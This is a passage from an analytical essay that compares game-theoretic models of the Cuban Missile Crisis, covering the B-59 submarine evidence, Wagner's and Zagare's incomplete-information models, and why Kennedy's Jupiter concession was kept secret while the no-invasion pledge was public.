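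The third incident is the most famous and has the weakest evidence. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. American ships' logs confirm that practice depth charges forced one of the submarines, B-59, to the surface on the evening of the 27th.

Accounts of what happened on board B-59 come from memories recorded decades later. The story first appeared in a Russian newspaper in 1995 and became widely known after a conference in Havana in 2002. Its main source is Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. In his account, published in translation by the National Security Archive, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, flew into a rage while the submarine was submerged and swore to sink the Americans and die. He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. This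 version contains a discussion but no vote. The better-known story of Arkhipov's lone refusal comes from what Orlov said in Havana.

Two other officers on board, Viktor Mikhailov and Anatoly Leonenko, remembered a second alarm after the submarine surfaced. Dixit and colleagues took this version from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly* and added it to their 2023 revision. American planes dropped flares to light their photographs, and Savitsky thought he was under attack. He ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, which delayed Arkhipov long enough for him to see an American ship signalling an apology. The captain of another submarine, Ryurik Ketov, told much the same story in 2012, but said Savitsky's order never reached the torpedo officer.

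Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997. In the National Security Archive's translation (2022), he describes low-flying planes, searchlights and more than 300 shells fired around the submarine. He says the captain could have dived instinctively and assumed the Americans were attacking. He leaves out his own part and mentions a nuclear weapon only when quoting a newspaper headline. A report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention any such incident on B-59.

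The Archive thinks that Arkhipov's talk implicitly confirms the others' accounts, and takes the commanders' silence in 1962 as a sign that they wanted to keep the matter secret. Radchenko finds the evidence unconvincing because it is all oral history. He had hoped that Russian files declassified in 2022 would settle the question, but they contained nothing about the incident, and he admits that this proves nothing either way. The commanders had a motive for silence, so the missing documents are only weak evidence against the story. But Mikhailov, Leonenko and Orlov did not witness the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Someone on B-59 probably talked of using the torpedo, but it is much less certain how close the crew came to firing it.

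These incidents support the claim that the leaders lacked full control, but they do not show that the risk was wholly outside their power. After Maultsby's flight, McNamara recalled another U-2 heading for the North Pole and cancelled the sampling missions. Kennedy did not order an attack in response to Anderson's death. According to Radchenko, Khrushchev cabled Pliyev before Kennedy's speech to forbid any use of nuclear weapons. In a model where leaders can lower *p* without conceding, they could hold out longer, and doing so until the 28th would be weaker evidence that they were not very averse to war. Dixit and colleagues suggest that future work could allow for some control over the risks.

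### Contemporary estimates of the chance of war

On 24 October, the day the blockade began, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20%. He later put it between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg was in one of the government's working groups during the crisis. According to Dixit and colleagues, he and his immediate superiors put the chance between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

Ellsberg's group reasoned that the United States had such an overwhelming nuclear advantage that a rational Khrushchev had to back down. This predicted Khrushchev's behaviour fairly well, but it left out the chance that a pilot, a gunner or a submarine captain would start a war first. Ellsberg later decided that the senior officials' higher estimates had been right. In a passage from his book reproduced in the blog post *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he puts the danger on 27 October far above one in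 a hundred, and above the one in ten that Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, had estimated. His examples are the submarine and the Cuban anti-aircraft gunners, who were firing at live targets for the first time and improving by the hour.

Daniel Ellsberg, author of *The Doomsday Machine*, told PBS that Americans had escaped self-annihilation by luck, and that Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been bluffing and meant to back off if necessary. If so, the chance that either would deliberately start a war was as low as Ellsberg's group had thought in 1962, and nearly all of the danger came from accidents.

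The model can't be used to choose between these estimates, because its daily risks were set partly to match Kennedy's. His 20% also has a different meaning in the model. Kennedy was apparently estimating the chance that the crisis would end in war, whereas the model's 20% is the chance that war breaks out on 24 October alone if neither side concedes that day. The model's overall chance of war from that date onwards is about 35%, well above Kennedy's estimate at the time but close to the lower end of his later range.

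Nobody can check these figures against a record of similar crises. The engineer Martin Hellman compares the years without nuclear war to a run of coin tosses, and argues that how each coin behaved in the air is also evidence. In 1962, he says, the coin "clearly teetered on its edge". That is a good reason to reject an estimate of one in a thousand, but it helps little in choosing between 10% and 40%.

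### Equal stakes and no bargain

Dixit and colleagues call their inputs guesses and report that changing the maximum cost to anything between 5 and 20 makes little difference. That is true of the last few thresholds and of the risk on 27 October, but the 16% overall chance of war depends heavily on the maximum, which nobody can measure. The chance is about 8% with a maximum of about 22 and below 2% with a maximum of 100, because far more leaders concede in the first few days. A maximum of 100 is not an extreme assumption, since it means that even the leader most afraid of nuclear war thinks it only a hundred times as bad as losing the contest over Cuba.

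The study also gives both sides the same *W*, *L* and range of costs, for lack of better information. Each side is then equally likely to concede, and the model can explain Khrushchev's concession only by saying that he happened to have the higher *C*. It leaves out the American advantages in the Caribbean, which Schelling thought crucial.

The two sides may behave differently even if their payoffs are identical. In the one-day crisis with costs up to 10, let the Americans' threshold be *a* and the Soviets' *b*. The same reasoning as before gives *a* = 10/*b* and *b* = 10/*a*, so any pair of thresholds between 1 and 10 whose product is 10 is an equilibrium. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 1, for example, the Americans never concede, and the Soviets concede unless they prefer war to losing, which has a 10% chance. The chance of war is 10% in all of these equilibria, but the likely loser differs. The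 last day of the thirteen-day game has the same structure. The old problem with Chicken is that the payoffs alone do not determine who swerves, and Dixit and colleagues assume it away by looking only for equilibria in which both sides use the same thresholds.

In the model, a concession also ends the danger immediately. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that this may not have been true in 1962. The Joint Chiefs still wanted an air strike after Khrushchev gave in, and work at the missile sites continued for a few days. Soviet leaders who doubted that Kennedy could restrain his generals had less reason to concede.

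The model's largest omission is the deal over Cuba and Turkey. Each leader can only concede or defy, so neither can make an offer or hold out for better terms.

Adding a bargain to the model would change the risk of war as well as the ending. If the two sides in the one-day crisis can arrange for the loser to lose only half as much and the winner to gain only half as much, the threshold falls from 3.16 to 2.24 and the chance of war drops from 10% to 5%. By this reckoning, the no-invasion pledge helped end the crisis by reducing what Khrushchev lost by retreating, whereas the model explains retreat by fear alone. Kennedy's reported fallback, a public trade that U Thant would propose, also suggests that bargaining mattered. In the model, a president who would still have defied on the 28th must have had a cost of war below 1.19, so that war was barely worse for him than losing. He would have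 had little reason to prepare a way out the evening before.

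## Uncertainty about the other side in the models of Wagner and Zagare

In the war of attrition, all that each leader learns about the other during the crisis is that he has not given way yet. Kennedy and Khrushchev learned much more, because they read each other's letters and speeches and watched each other's ships and aircraft. By the end, Khrushchev's view of Kennedy had changed greatly. In 1989 the political scientist Harrison Wagner became the first to analyse the crisis with the modern theory of games of incomplete information. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) lists his study as one of a few that applied the theory to particular events. O'Neill thought the theory could also deal with cases in which a player misjudges an opponent, for which others had invented hypergames.

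### Wagner's inferences from the moves

Wagner built a game tree that broadly follows the order of the decisions in 1962. He then worked backwards through it, asking what each leader must have wanted and believed for his actual choices to have been rational. The solution is a *sequential equilibrium*, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium with an extra restriction on what players may believe after an unexpected move.

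The sketch below shows the kind of sequence involved and treats an American attack as war. Its numbers are Soviet payoffs on the same scale as the earlier examples, not Wagner's own.

```
USSR --- sends no missiles -----------------------> 0
 |
 +-- sends them --- US --- accepts them ----------> 2
                     |
                     +---- attacks at once -------> -8
                     |
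                     +---- demands removal --- USSR --- removes them --> -4

|

+-- holds out --- US --- gives up --> 2

|

+---- attacks ---> -8
```

Wagner thought it "extremely unlikely" that Khrushchev preferred the final settlement to never having sent the missiles. On this view, Khrushchev can't have foreseen the settlement. In the sketch, he ends up with −4 when he could have had 0. This result depends on how he valued the settlement. He told Novotný that he had won, and if the no-invasion pledge and the removal of the Jupiters were worth more to him than the embarrassment of retreat, sending the missiles wasn't a mistake. His colleagues on the Presidium evidently thought it was, since they held it against him when they dismissed him.

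Wagner also inferred what Khrushchev must have believed about *p*, the chance that Kennedy would attack if Khrushchev held out. As in the textbook brinkmanship game, holding out is worth 2 − 10*p*, which is better than the −4 from removing the missiles as long as *p* is below 0.6. Khrushchev must have thought *p* was below 0.6, because otherwise he would have expected to remove the missiles as soon as Kennedy demanded it, and he would never have sent them. If he expected any president at least to demand removal, and planned to hold out to the end, he needed to think *p* was below 0.2.

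Wagner concluded that Kennedy chose a limited demand because he thought an attack would probably lead to all-out war. A president can also still attack if a demand fails, so one who is prepared to attack loses only time by making a demand first. Time mattered in 1962, however, because Soviet crews were finishing the missile sites.

Khrushchev did not stop work on the sites when Kennedy demanded it. According to Zagare, Wagner's equilibrium implies that this refusal gave Khrushchev valuable information about Kennedy, which eventually made a compromise possible. Suppose that in the sketch Khrushchev starts with *p* at 0.15 and, while the work goes on, watches for American preparations to attack. A president who means to attack always makes them. One who doesn't makes them one time in ten, as a bluff. By Bayes' rule, the sight of preparations raises *p* to

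0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 0.64.

That is above 0.6, so Khrushchev removes the missiles. If he had stopped work on the first day, neither kind of president would have needed to prepare an attack, so he could not have told them apart.

Preparations for an attack persuade Khrushchev only if bluffing is rare. If presidents who didn't mean to attack bluffed more than about 12% of the time, his estimate of the probability of an attack would stay below 0.6 and he would not back down. Preparations are informative if they are expensive or dangerous enough to deter most bluffers.

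The last days of the crisis fit this account fairly well. The historians Fursenko and Naftali write that early on 26 October Khrushchev received many reports that the Americans were preparing to attack the next day, and he wrote his private letter that Friday. On the 27th, when he had begun to doubt that an attack would come, he asked for the Jupiters as well. He demanded less when he thought Kennedy was likely to attack and more when he doubted it. However, the Presidium had already agreed in principle to withdraw the missiles on the 25th, before those reports arrived.

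### Bargaining or risk-taking

Wagner concluded that the crisis was an exercise in bargaining and gathering information, not the "competition in risk taking" that Schelling had described. But the two descriptions overlap. A leader who waits to see whether his opponent will attack risks being attacked in order to learn, and the players in Powell's model also learn about each other from how long they hold on. Wagner and Powell still differ on the source of the danger, since Powell's players fear events that nobody controls, while Wagner's Khrushchev had to worry about what Kennedy would decide.

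Wagner based his conclusion partly on the mistaken belief, which he took from the political scientist Richard Betts, that the Soviets never put their bombers on alert. Leaving them off alert would be odd for a government trying to outdo its opponent in taking risks. Soviet forces were on full alert by 26 October. Zagare noticed the error but still thinks that Wagner was right to reject Schelling's interpretation, because the Soviets did not let the Americans know about the alert.

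This is a good defence as far as Soviet intentions go. But forces on alert can cause an accident whether or not the other side has noticed them, so the crisis was more dangerous than Wagner thought. The defence also applies only to the Soviet side, since LeMay had let Soviet radar see his bombers.

### The Asymmetric Escalation Game

Zagare regards Wagner's model as a plausible description of the crisis, but not as a compelling explanation. His own explanation uses a game that he and the mathematician Marc Kilgour designed for conflicts in general. One player, Challenger, may try to change the status quo, which the other, Defender, wants to preserve. In 1962 the Soviet Union was Challenger and the United States was Defender. *Asymmetric Escalation Game* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2009), an appendix to their book *Perfect Deterrence*, gives the exact order of the payoffs.

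```
CHALLENGER --- leaves things as they are -----------> Status Quo
 |
 +-- demands a change --- DEFENDER
                           |
                           +-- gives in ------------> Defender Concedes
                           |
                           +-- responds in kind --- CHALLENGER
                           |                         |
                           |                         +-- holds back -> Limited Conflict
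                           |                         |
                           |                         +-- escalates --- DEFENDER
                           |                                            |
                           |                                            +-- backs off -> Challenger Wins
                           |                                            |
                           |                                            +-- escalates -> All-Out Conflict
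                           |
                           +-- escalates --- CHALLENGER

|

+-- backs off --> Defender Wins

|

+-- escalates --> All-Out Conflict
```

A player escalates by crossing a line that both players regard as the start of a different level of conflict. Zagare treats sending the missiles in 1962 as the demand and the blockade as a response in kind. The United States would have escalated by launching an air strike or invading. The Soviets could have escalated by running the blockade and continuing work on the missile sites.

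The table gives each outcome in the terms of 1962, with the ranks that Zagare and Kilgour assume. The best outcome is 6.

| Outcome | What it would have meant in 1962 | Soviet rank | American rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status Quo | No missiles in Cuba | 5 | 6 |
| Defender Concedes | The Americans accept the missiles | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Limited Conflict | Blockade, and the Soviets do not escalate | 3 | 3 or 4 |
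| Challenger Wins | The Soviets run the blockade and the Americans back off | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Defender Wins | The Americans strike and the Soviets accept it | 1 or 2 | 5 |
| All-Out Conflict | Both sides escalate | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

The fixed ranks follow from the general assumptions that each player would rather win than lose, and in either case at the lowest level of conflict. Zagare and Kilgour leave three comparisons open, and these define the types. A *hard* Soviet leadership would rather fight an all-out war than back off after an American escalation, and a soft one would not.

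The American president may or may not be willing to carry out each of two threats, so there are four American types. A *tactically* hard president would rather respond in kind and have a limited conflict than accept the missiles. A *strategically* hard one would rather fight an all-out war than back off after a Soviet escalation. The next table includes Soviet estimates chosen to illustrate the calculation.

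| American type | Prefers a limited conflict to giving in | Would counter-escalate | Soviet estimate before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard at both levels | yes | yes | 0.10 |
| Hard tactically, soft strategically | yes | no | 0.05 |
| Soft tactically, hard strategically | no | yes | 0.05 |
| Soft at both levels | no | no | 0.80 |

### What Khrushchev could infer from the blockade

In the *Constrained Limited-Response equilibrium*, the Soviets always make their demand, expecting the Americans to give in. Tactically soft presidents do, but tactically hard ones respond in kind. This surprises the Soviets, who now think the Americans might well counter-escalate. They therefore hold back, and the conflict stays limited.

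The calculation starts with the Soviets' last decision. After a response in kind, they can hold back and get a limited conflict, or escalate and hope that the Americans back off. Let *r* be the chance that the Americans would counter-escalate. Write *c*<sub>ED</sub> for the Soviet payoff if they escalate and win, *c*<sub>DD</sub> for a limited conflict and *c*<sub>EE</sub> for all-out war. Escalation is the better choice if

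(1 − *r*)*c*<sub>ED</sub> + *r* *c*<sub>EE</sub> > *c*<sub>DD</sub>,

which means that *r* must be below

(*c*<sub>ED</sub> − *c*<sub>DD</sub>) ÷ (*c*<sub>ED</sub> − *c*<sub>EE</sub>).

If the three payoffs are 3, 2 and −10, the threshold is 1/13, or about 0.08. The Soviets should escalate only if they are at least 92% sure that the Americans would back off.

Before the crisis they think that the Americans would counter-escalate with probability 0.15, adding the first and third rows of the table. Once they see a response in kind, they can rule out the two tactically soft types. The chance that the remaining president is hard at both levels is

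0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05) = 2/3,

which is far above the threshold, so they hold back.

Sending the missiles still made sense for the Soviets at the start. Their payoff is 5 if the Americans accept the missiles, 2 if the Americans respond in kind, and 4 for the status quo. If the chance of a response in kind is *t*, sending the missiles is worth 5(1 − *t*) + 2*t*, or 5 − 3*t*, which is more than 4 when *t* is below 1/3. In the example, *t* is only 0.15.

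The Americans' choice of a blockade depends on what they believe about the Soviets. Suppose that the United States also gets 3 if it escalates and wins, 2 from a limited conflict and −10 from all-out war. If the Soviet leaders will hold back after a blockade, an air strike is better only if the chance that they would retaliate against it is below the same 1/13. Zagare takes Kennedy's estimate of at least one in three to be the risk that an air strike or an invasion would start a superpower war. On that reading, the estimate was more than four times the limit. Sorensen's account also supports the model on this point, since he wrote that the advisers thought the blockade the course "most likely to secure our limited objective" at the lowest cost.

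This answers the three questions Zagare thinks an explanation must cover. The Soviets sent the missiles because they expected no response, the Americans limited their response because they feared all-out war, and the Soviets then held back because they had changed their minds about the Americans.

### The equilibrium that leads to war

Zagare chose this equilibrium over one that begins the same way but can end in war. In the *Escalatory Limited-Response equilibrium*, the Soviets again expect the Americans to give in and again see a response in kind. This time they think the president is very probably a bluffer, tactically hard but strategically soft, so hard Soviet leaders sometimes escalate. The Americans usually back off, but if the president is hard at both levels, all-out war follows.

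Zagare rejects this equilibrium for 1962 because Khrushchev had no reason to escalate after the blockade. Fursenko and Naftali write that he was by then convinced he could not keep ballistic missiles in Cuba without going to war.

Zagare distinguishes the two equilibria by which American type is likelier. In the equilibrium that ends in a limited conflict, a president who responds in kind is more likely than not to be hard at both levels. When the payoffs include nuclear war, this condition can be much weaker. At a threshold of 1/13, the Soviets hold back even if they think bluffers are up to twelve times as common as presidents who are hard at both levels. In the example, where tactically hard presidents have a total probability of 0.15, the Soviets would escalate only if they put the probability of a president who is hard at both levels below about 1.2%. A modest fear that Kennedy would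 fight is therefore enough to explain Khrushchev's retreat.

### Bosnia in 1908, Europe in 1914 and Cuba in 1962

A general model should apply to other crises. In 2025 Zagare used this model to compare the Cuban crisis with two crises before the First World War. In both of these, Austria-Hungary was Challenger and Russia was Defender.

In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, which it had administered for thirty years though they formally belonged to Turkey. Serbia wanted the provinces too, and Russia backed its demand for compensation. But Russia was still recovering from its 1905 defeat by Japan and political upheaval at home, and its ally France stayed out of the dispute. When Germany demanded a yes-or-no answer, Russia accepted the annexation. Zagare explains this with the *No-Response equilibrium*, in which Challenger always makes its demand and Defender always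 gives in, because it expects Challenger to escalate against any resistance.

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia again. This time Russia had rearmed and had France's firm support. On 29 July Russia ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, which Zagare treats as a response in kind. The order surprised Berlin and Vienna. German leaders decided Russia was serious and urged Vienna to negotiate. The Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, believed he could keep Russia talking while the army crushed Serbia. Austria-Hungary pressed on, Russia mobilised fully, and a general war followed.

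| | Bosnia, 1908–09 | July 1914 | Cuba, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger and Defender | Austria-Hungary and Russia | Austria-Hungary and Russia | Soviet Union and United States |
| Response in kind | none | partial mobilisation | blockade |
| Challenger's view of Defender afterwards | does not arise | would back off | would fight |
| Equilibrium | No-Response | Escalatory Limited-Response | Constrained Limited-Response |
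| Outcome | Russia gives in | world war | limited conflict |

In both 1914 and 1962, Challenger expected no serious resistance and met some. The Austrians thought the resistance was hollow, but Khrushchev did not. Zagare concludes that the model explains all three endings by differences in the players' beliefs.

But the payoffs changed between the crises as well as the beliefs. Suppose that Challenger's payoff from all-out war was 0 in 1914 instead of −10, with 3 and 2 as before. Challenger would then escalate if it thought the probability of counter-escalation was below 1/3, rather than 1/13. A Challenger who put that probability at 1/5 would escalate in 1914 and hold back in 1962, with the same beliefs. Nuclear weapons could account for much of the difference, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of Khrushchev's better judgement.

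The July crisis also fits the model awkwardly. Players in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium share an understanding of what each move implies, but Berlin and Vienna drew opposite conclusions from the same signal. Zagare notes that the German view matches the equilibrium that ends in a limited conflict, while the Austrian view matches the one that can end in war. He gives priority to Vienna because its decisions mattered most, which is reasonable, but it means he had to know which government to follow before he could say which equilibrium applied.

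### Revealed and posited preferences

Zagare disagrees with Wagner mainly about method. With *revealed preferences*, a modeller builds a game tree for the particular event and infers what the players wanted from their choices. With *posited preferences*, the modeller starts from a general game with assumptions about what such players usually want, and has an explanation if the actual choices match one of the game's equilibria. Riker and Peter Ordeshook drew this distinction in 1973.

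Zagare objects that explanations like Wagner's are nearly circular, because the model was built from the same facts it fits. He borrows the philosopher Abraham Kaplan's idea that explaining something means showing that it is a special case of something known in general. He also complains that Wagner's approach gives no way to identify other equilibria, let alone rule them out.

He also argues that behaviour often fails to reveal preferences. In July 1914 the government in Vienna did everything it could to avoid mediation. The political scientist Jack Levy inferred that it preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, while the historian William Jannen argued that it didn't believe Russia would intervene. Austria's behaviour fits both accounts, so a modeller could build two incompatible explanations from the same choices. A player's last move usually reveals what it prefers because nothing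 comes after it, but earlier moves may not, just as a voter may pass over a favourite candidate who has no chance of winning.

This second argument is the stronger one, and it applies to 1962. Khrushchev's decision to send the missiles could reflect a strong desire to have them in Cuba or a low opinion of Kennedy's resolve, and we can't tell which from the decision alone.

The charge of circularity is only partly fair, because later evidence could test Wagner's inferences about what Khrushchev believed. Wagner wrote in 1989, before the Presidium's notes were available, and those notes could have contradicted him by showing that Khrushchev had expected a blockade and meant from the start to trade the missiles away. Other evidence, such as Khrushchev's remark to his son that Kennedy would make a fuss and then agree, supports Wagner's view that Khrushchev thought a military response unlikely.

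O'Neill wrote that a model of a past event deserves no credit for prediction, since everybody knows the outcome, but that it does provide a structure for the story of each side's decisions. This applies to both Wagner's and Zagare's models. Riker and Ordeshook thought that social scientists move back and forth between the two methods. Zagare agrees but insists that most studies rely mainly on one.

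### How well Zagare's own model does

Zagare faults Wagner for not ruling out other equilibria, but his own game has the same problem. Whatever the players' initial beliefs, the No-Response equilibrium exists alongside exactly one of four others. Two of these lead to a limited response and two to no demand at all. Zagare and Kilgour exclude a further family of equilibria because it rests on implausible beliefs. The game therefore allows both a blockade followed by Soviet restraint and an equilibrium in which Kennedy accepts the missiles. Kennedy did not accept them, but Zagare cannot rule out that outcome from the game alone.

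Game theory may offer a remedy. The No-Response equilibrium depends on what the Soviets would think if the Americans unexpectedly responded. With the payoffs above, they would have to think it less than 8% likely that a president who responded would also counter-escalate. Yet a president who is willing to fight has less to fear from responding than a bluffer, because if the Soviets escalate he can choose a war that he prefers to backing off, while the bluffer loses. Whenever a bluffer would gain by responding, a fully hard president would gain at least as much. The Soviets should therefore take an unexpected blockade as a sign that the president would fight, and hold back, which gives tactically hard presidents a reason to respond after all.

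Some stricter definitions of equilibrium include this kind of reasoning. O'Neill's survey describes one of them, the "universally divine" equilibrium, which Barry Nalebuff applied to governments that want a reputation for toughness. If Zagare adopted it, he would lose the No-Response equilibrium and have at most one plausible equilibrium for any given set of starting beliefs. He would also lose his explanation of 1908, but that would be a small loss, because Russia's surrender is also the most likely outcome under the two limited-response equilibria.

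If Defender, the United States, thinks that Challenger is probably hard, it never escalates first in any equilibrium that Zagare considers plausible, which rules out an immediate air strike. This result is stronger than any Wagner could offer about Kennedy's choice, but it assumes that Kennedy thought Khrushchev probably preferred all-out war to accepting a strike, and Kennedy himself put the odds no higher than even.

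Zagare assumes the players' general preferences but leaves open the three comparisons that decide which equilibria exist. He settles them for each crisis from the historical record, working out afterwards which players were hard and what each believed. This is better than inferring beliefs from the players' choices, because letters and minutes are separate evidence, but it makes his method much closer to Wagner's than he suggests. For more general support, he cites statistical tests of the wider theory by Quackenbush, the critic of Schelling mentioned earlier, which don't depend on reading any one crisis correctly.

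The evidence about Khrushchev's change of mind also fits the model imperfectly. In the game the Soviets revise their estimate because they see a response in kind, but the actual reassessment began before Kennedy's speech reached Moscow. Fursenko and Naftali found no single piece of information that changed Khrushchev's mind, and Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, in their study of the crisis, say there is little evidence of exactly why he changed it. The blockade could still have been the main cause, and Khrushchev proposed to withdraw the day after it took effect. But the model reduces several days of reports, guesses and fear to a single update.

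The Soviets also kept working on the missile sites during those days, which by Zagare's own description would have been part of escalating. Wagner treated the same work as a way for them to find out what Kennedy would do. Zagare's game gives the Soviets one chance to hold back or escalate, so it cannot represent a government that defies a demand for a week while deciding what to do.

The most serious difficulty is representing how the crisis ended. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, used a generic two-stage escalation model to ask whether and when conflicts can stay limited. The game is well suited to that question, but "limited conflict" describes only how far the fighting went, not who got what, and the Soviet Union has no move called withdrawal. The outcome would have been a limited conflict whether the missiles had stayed in Cuba behind a permanent blockade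 or Khrushchev had withdrawn them for nothing.

Zagare says that a limited conflict has to end in a political settlement, and he treats the bargaining after Khrushchev's letter of 26 October as haggling over details. Yet he rejects Schelling's interpretation because models such as Powell's leave out the compromise. His own model allows for a compromise but can't distinguish one from a Soviet defeat. The no-invasion pledge and the Jupiters, his reasons for calling the result a compromise, don't enter the payoffs.

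## Why one concession was public and the other secret

Kennedy made his promise not to invade Cuba public but kept his promise to remove the Jupiters secret. Most models of the crisis leave out both promises or combine them into a single outcome, so they can't explain why he treated the two differently. Early critics of the settlement, as Bernstein summarised them, complained that Khrushchev had to trust a "hedged, private promise" and accept a public defeat that Kennedy could have spared him by openly agreeing to trade the bases.

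To explain Kennedy's choice, a model must let a leader decide what to concede and, separately, who will find out. Political scientists have built such models since the 1990s, mostly for crises in general.

### The price of a public stand

*Audience costs* are the political penalty a leader suffers for publicly making a threat or commitment and then backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The penalty for backing down grows over time, whereas in the game of Dixit and colleagues it is the chance of an accidental war that grows from day to day.

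In the payoffs used earlier, letting the missiles stay is worth −2 to the United States and war −10. Suppose each day of public confrontation lowers the American payoff from retreat by 1. After eight days, the president would lose as much by backing down as by fighting. Soft Soviet leaders get −4 from withdrawal and −8 from war. If their payoff from withdrawal falls by only a quarter of a point a day, they take sixteen days to reach the same position. Between days eight and sixteen, only the Soviets would still rather retreat than fight. Leaders who are bluffing back down before retreat becomes as bad as war, so each day that leaders hold out makes it more likely that they are not bluffing.

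Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down. He also argued that the visible balance of military power has no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both sides already took it into account when deciding to start one. If so, the local superiority that Schelling thought crucial in the Caribbean would have had little direct effect during the crisis.

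Applied to Cuba, the theory offers an answer to Harsanyi's objection that a president with Chicken's preferences would not really strike. Such a president can change his own preferences by taking a public stand, as Kennedy did on 22 October. The Soviet Union, where the public had less power over its leaders, then withdrew.

The fit is worse in September, when Kennedy's public warnings failed to stop the deployment. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel 2023), a master's thesis on the signals the two leaders sent in 1962, quotes Kennedy on 16 October, when he was puzzled because his press statement had been "so clear". The warnings may have come too late, since Soviet ships had been sailing for weeks. Khrushchev also had his own audience in the Presidium, which later dismissed him.

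Trachtenberg tested the theory against past crises in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). According to Framel, he found that leaders rarely make the direct threats the theory depends on. When the stakes are high, they prefer vague statements that leave them room to bargain. Kennedy was clear that the missiles had to go, but he had the language suggesting an invasion cut from his speech, so he never told the public how he would remove them.

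A standard reply to such evidence is that nobody can measure audience costs, because leaders who expected large ones would never back down and so would never incur them. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018) describe this as the conventional view in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, and some researchers have called the costs the "dark matter" of political science. The same foresight could explain why leaders avoid clear threats. But then, although the costs would exist, leaders would not be risking them to prove their resolve, as Fearon argued they do.

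The Jupiter promise carried a slightly different political risk. Kennedy did not retreat from his public stand, because the Soviet missiles left Cuba, but he feared being seen to trade an ally's weapons for their removal. The audience included Turkey and NATO, which a fuller model might treat as players, and members of his own government. Bundy recalled in his memoir, excerpted by the National Security Archive, that even a private assurance might have looked like a betrayal of an ally to some "in our own closest councils".

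### Private threats and public demands

Fearon's theory explains why a leader might go public. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, asked why leaders so often don't. In his model, both the side that makes a threat and the side that receives it face an audience. A private threat is less believable because its maker can drop it without embarrassment, but the other side can also give in without embarrassment. Kurizaki showed that a private threat of limited credibility can therefore be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

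Suppose half of the soft Soviet leaders' loss from withdrawing is humiliation, so that withdrawal is worth −4 to them in public and −2 in private. As in the sketch based on Wagner's model, holding out is worth 2 − 10*p*, where *p* is the chance that the Americans will attack. The Soviets give in to a public threat if *p* is above 0.6 and to a private one if it is above 0.4. They will therefore give in to a private threat that they think has a 45% chance of being carried out, but not to a public one with a 55% chance.

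Kurizaki illustrated his model with a dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada, not with Cuba. In the Cuban crisis, it applies best to the week before Kennedy's speech, when the missiles and their discovery were both secret. Khrushchev could then have withdrawn them with little public embarrassment, though a private warning would also have given his crews time to prepare.

Once President Kennedy had spoken, the Soviet withdrawal was bound to be public, but secrecy could still soften the final deadline. Dobrynin's cable of 27 October records Robert Kennedy stressing that he was making "a request, and not an ultimatum", and Dobrynin replying that his government would accept no ultimatums. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy remembered calling it a statement of fact and adding that the Americans would remove the bases if the Soviets did not. The accounts differ on how blunt he was,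 but in both he avoided calling the demand an ultimatum, which would have made it shameful to comply.

In a 2005 game by the political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, each negotiator can publicly commit to a demand before talks begin, but faces a penalty for giving it up. If only one commits, it gains leverage. If both do, and the penalties are similar, they deadlock over demands that cannot both be met. Each would commit whatever the other did, so neither can avoid the deadlock alone, but secret talks are a way to prevent it. Framel reports that in a later article on crises, Leventoğlu and Tarar again found that public statements of resolve narrow the range of possible settlements and that private negotiation can make peace easier to reach.

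Their general model bears on 27 October, when Khrushchev publicly demanded that the US remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The day before, he had privately asked only for a pledge not to invade Cuba. Framel quotes Kennedy's reaction: "Why wouldn't they say it in private if they were serious?" If Khrushchev had raised the Jupiters in his private letter, Kennedy could have agreed without anyone noticing. After the broadcast, any open agreement would have looked like giving in. The broadcast also hurt Khrushchev, because a settlement that didn't mention Turkey would now look like a defeat.

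### A trade that works only in secret

An invented example shows when secrecy makes the difference. On the scale used before, suppose no settlement on 27 October is worth −2 to Kennedy and −3 to Khrushchev, while a withdrawal in return for the no-invasion pledge alone is worth 1 to Kennedy and −4 to Khrushchev.

Kennedy loses half a point by removing the Jupiters because he has to placate Turkey, while Khrushchev gains 1.5 points even if the removal is secret. Khrushchev's most important audience was the Presidium, which was small enough to be told in secret. Sorensen said in 1989 that Kennedy had seen how much it would help Khrushchev to tell his colleagues there that the missiles would be leaving Turkey. If the trade is public, Kennedy loses a further 3 points with allies and domestic opponents, and Khrushchev gains a further point in prestige.

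| Settlement | Kennedy | Khrushchev | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −3 | The crisis goes on |
| No-invasion pledge only | 1 | −4 | Khrushchev refuses |
| Pledge and secret promise about the Jupiters | 0.5 | −2.5 | Both accept |
| Pledge and public promise about the Jupiters | −2.5 | −1.5 | Kennedy refuses |

The same result holds for other numbers. Let *c* be Kennedy's loss from a secret removal, *v* Khrushchev's gain from it, and *k* the amount publicity adds to Kennedy's loss. Both leaders accept the secret trade if *c* is at most 3 and *v* is at least 1. Kennedy refuses the public one if *c* + *k* is more than 3. Khrushchev's extra prestige would matter only if he could offer something in return for publicity, and here publicity would gain him 1 point while Kennedy lost 3.

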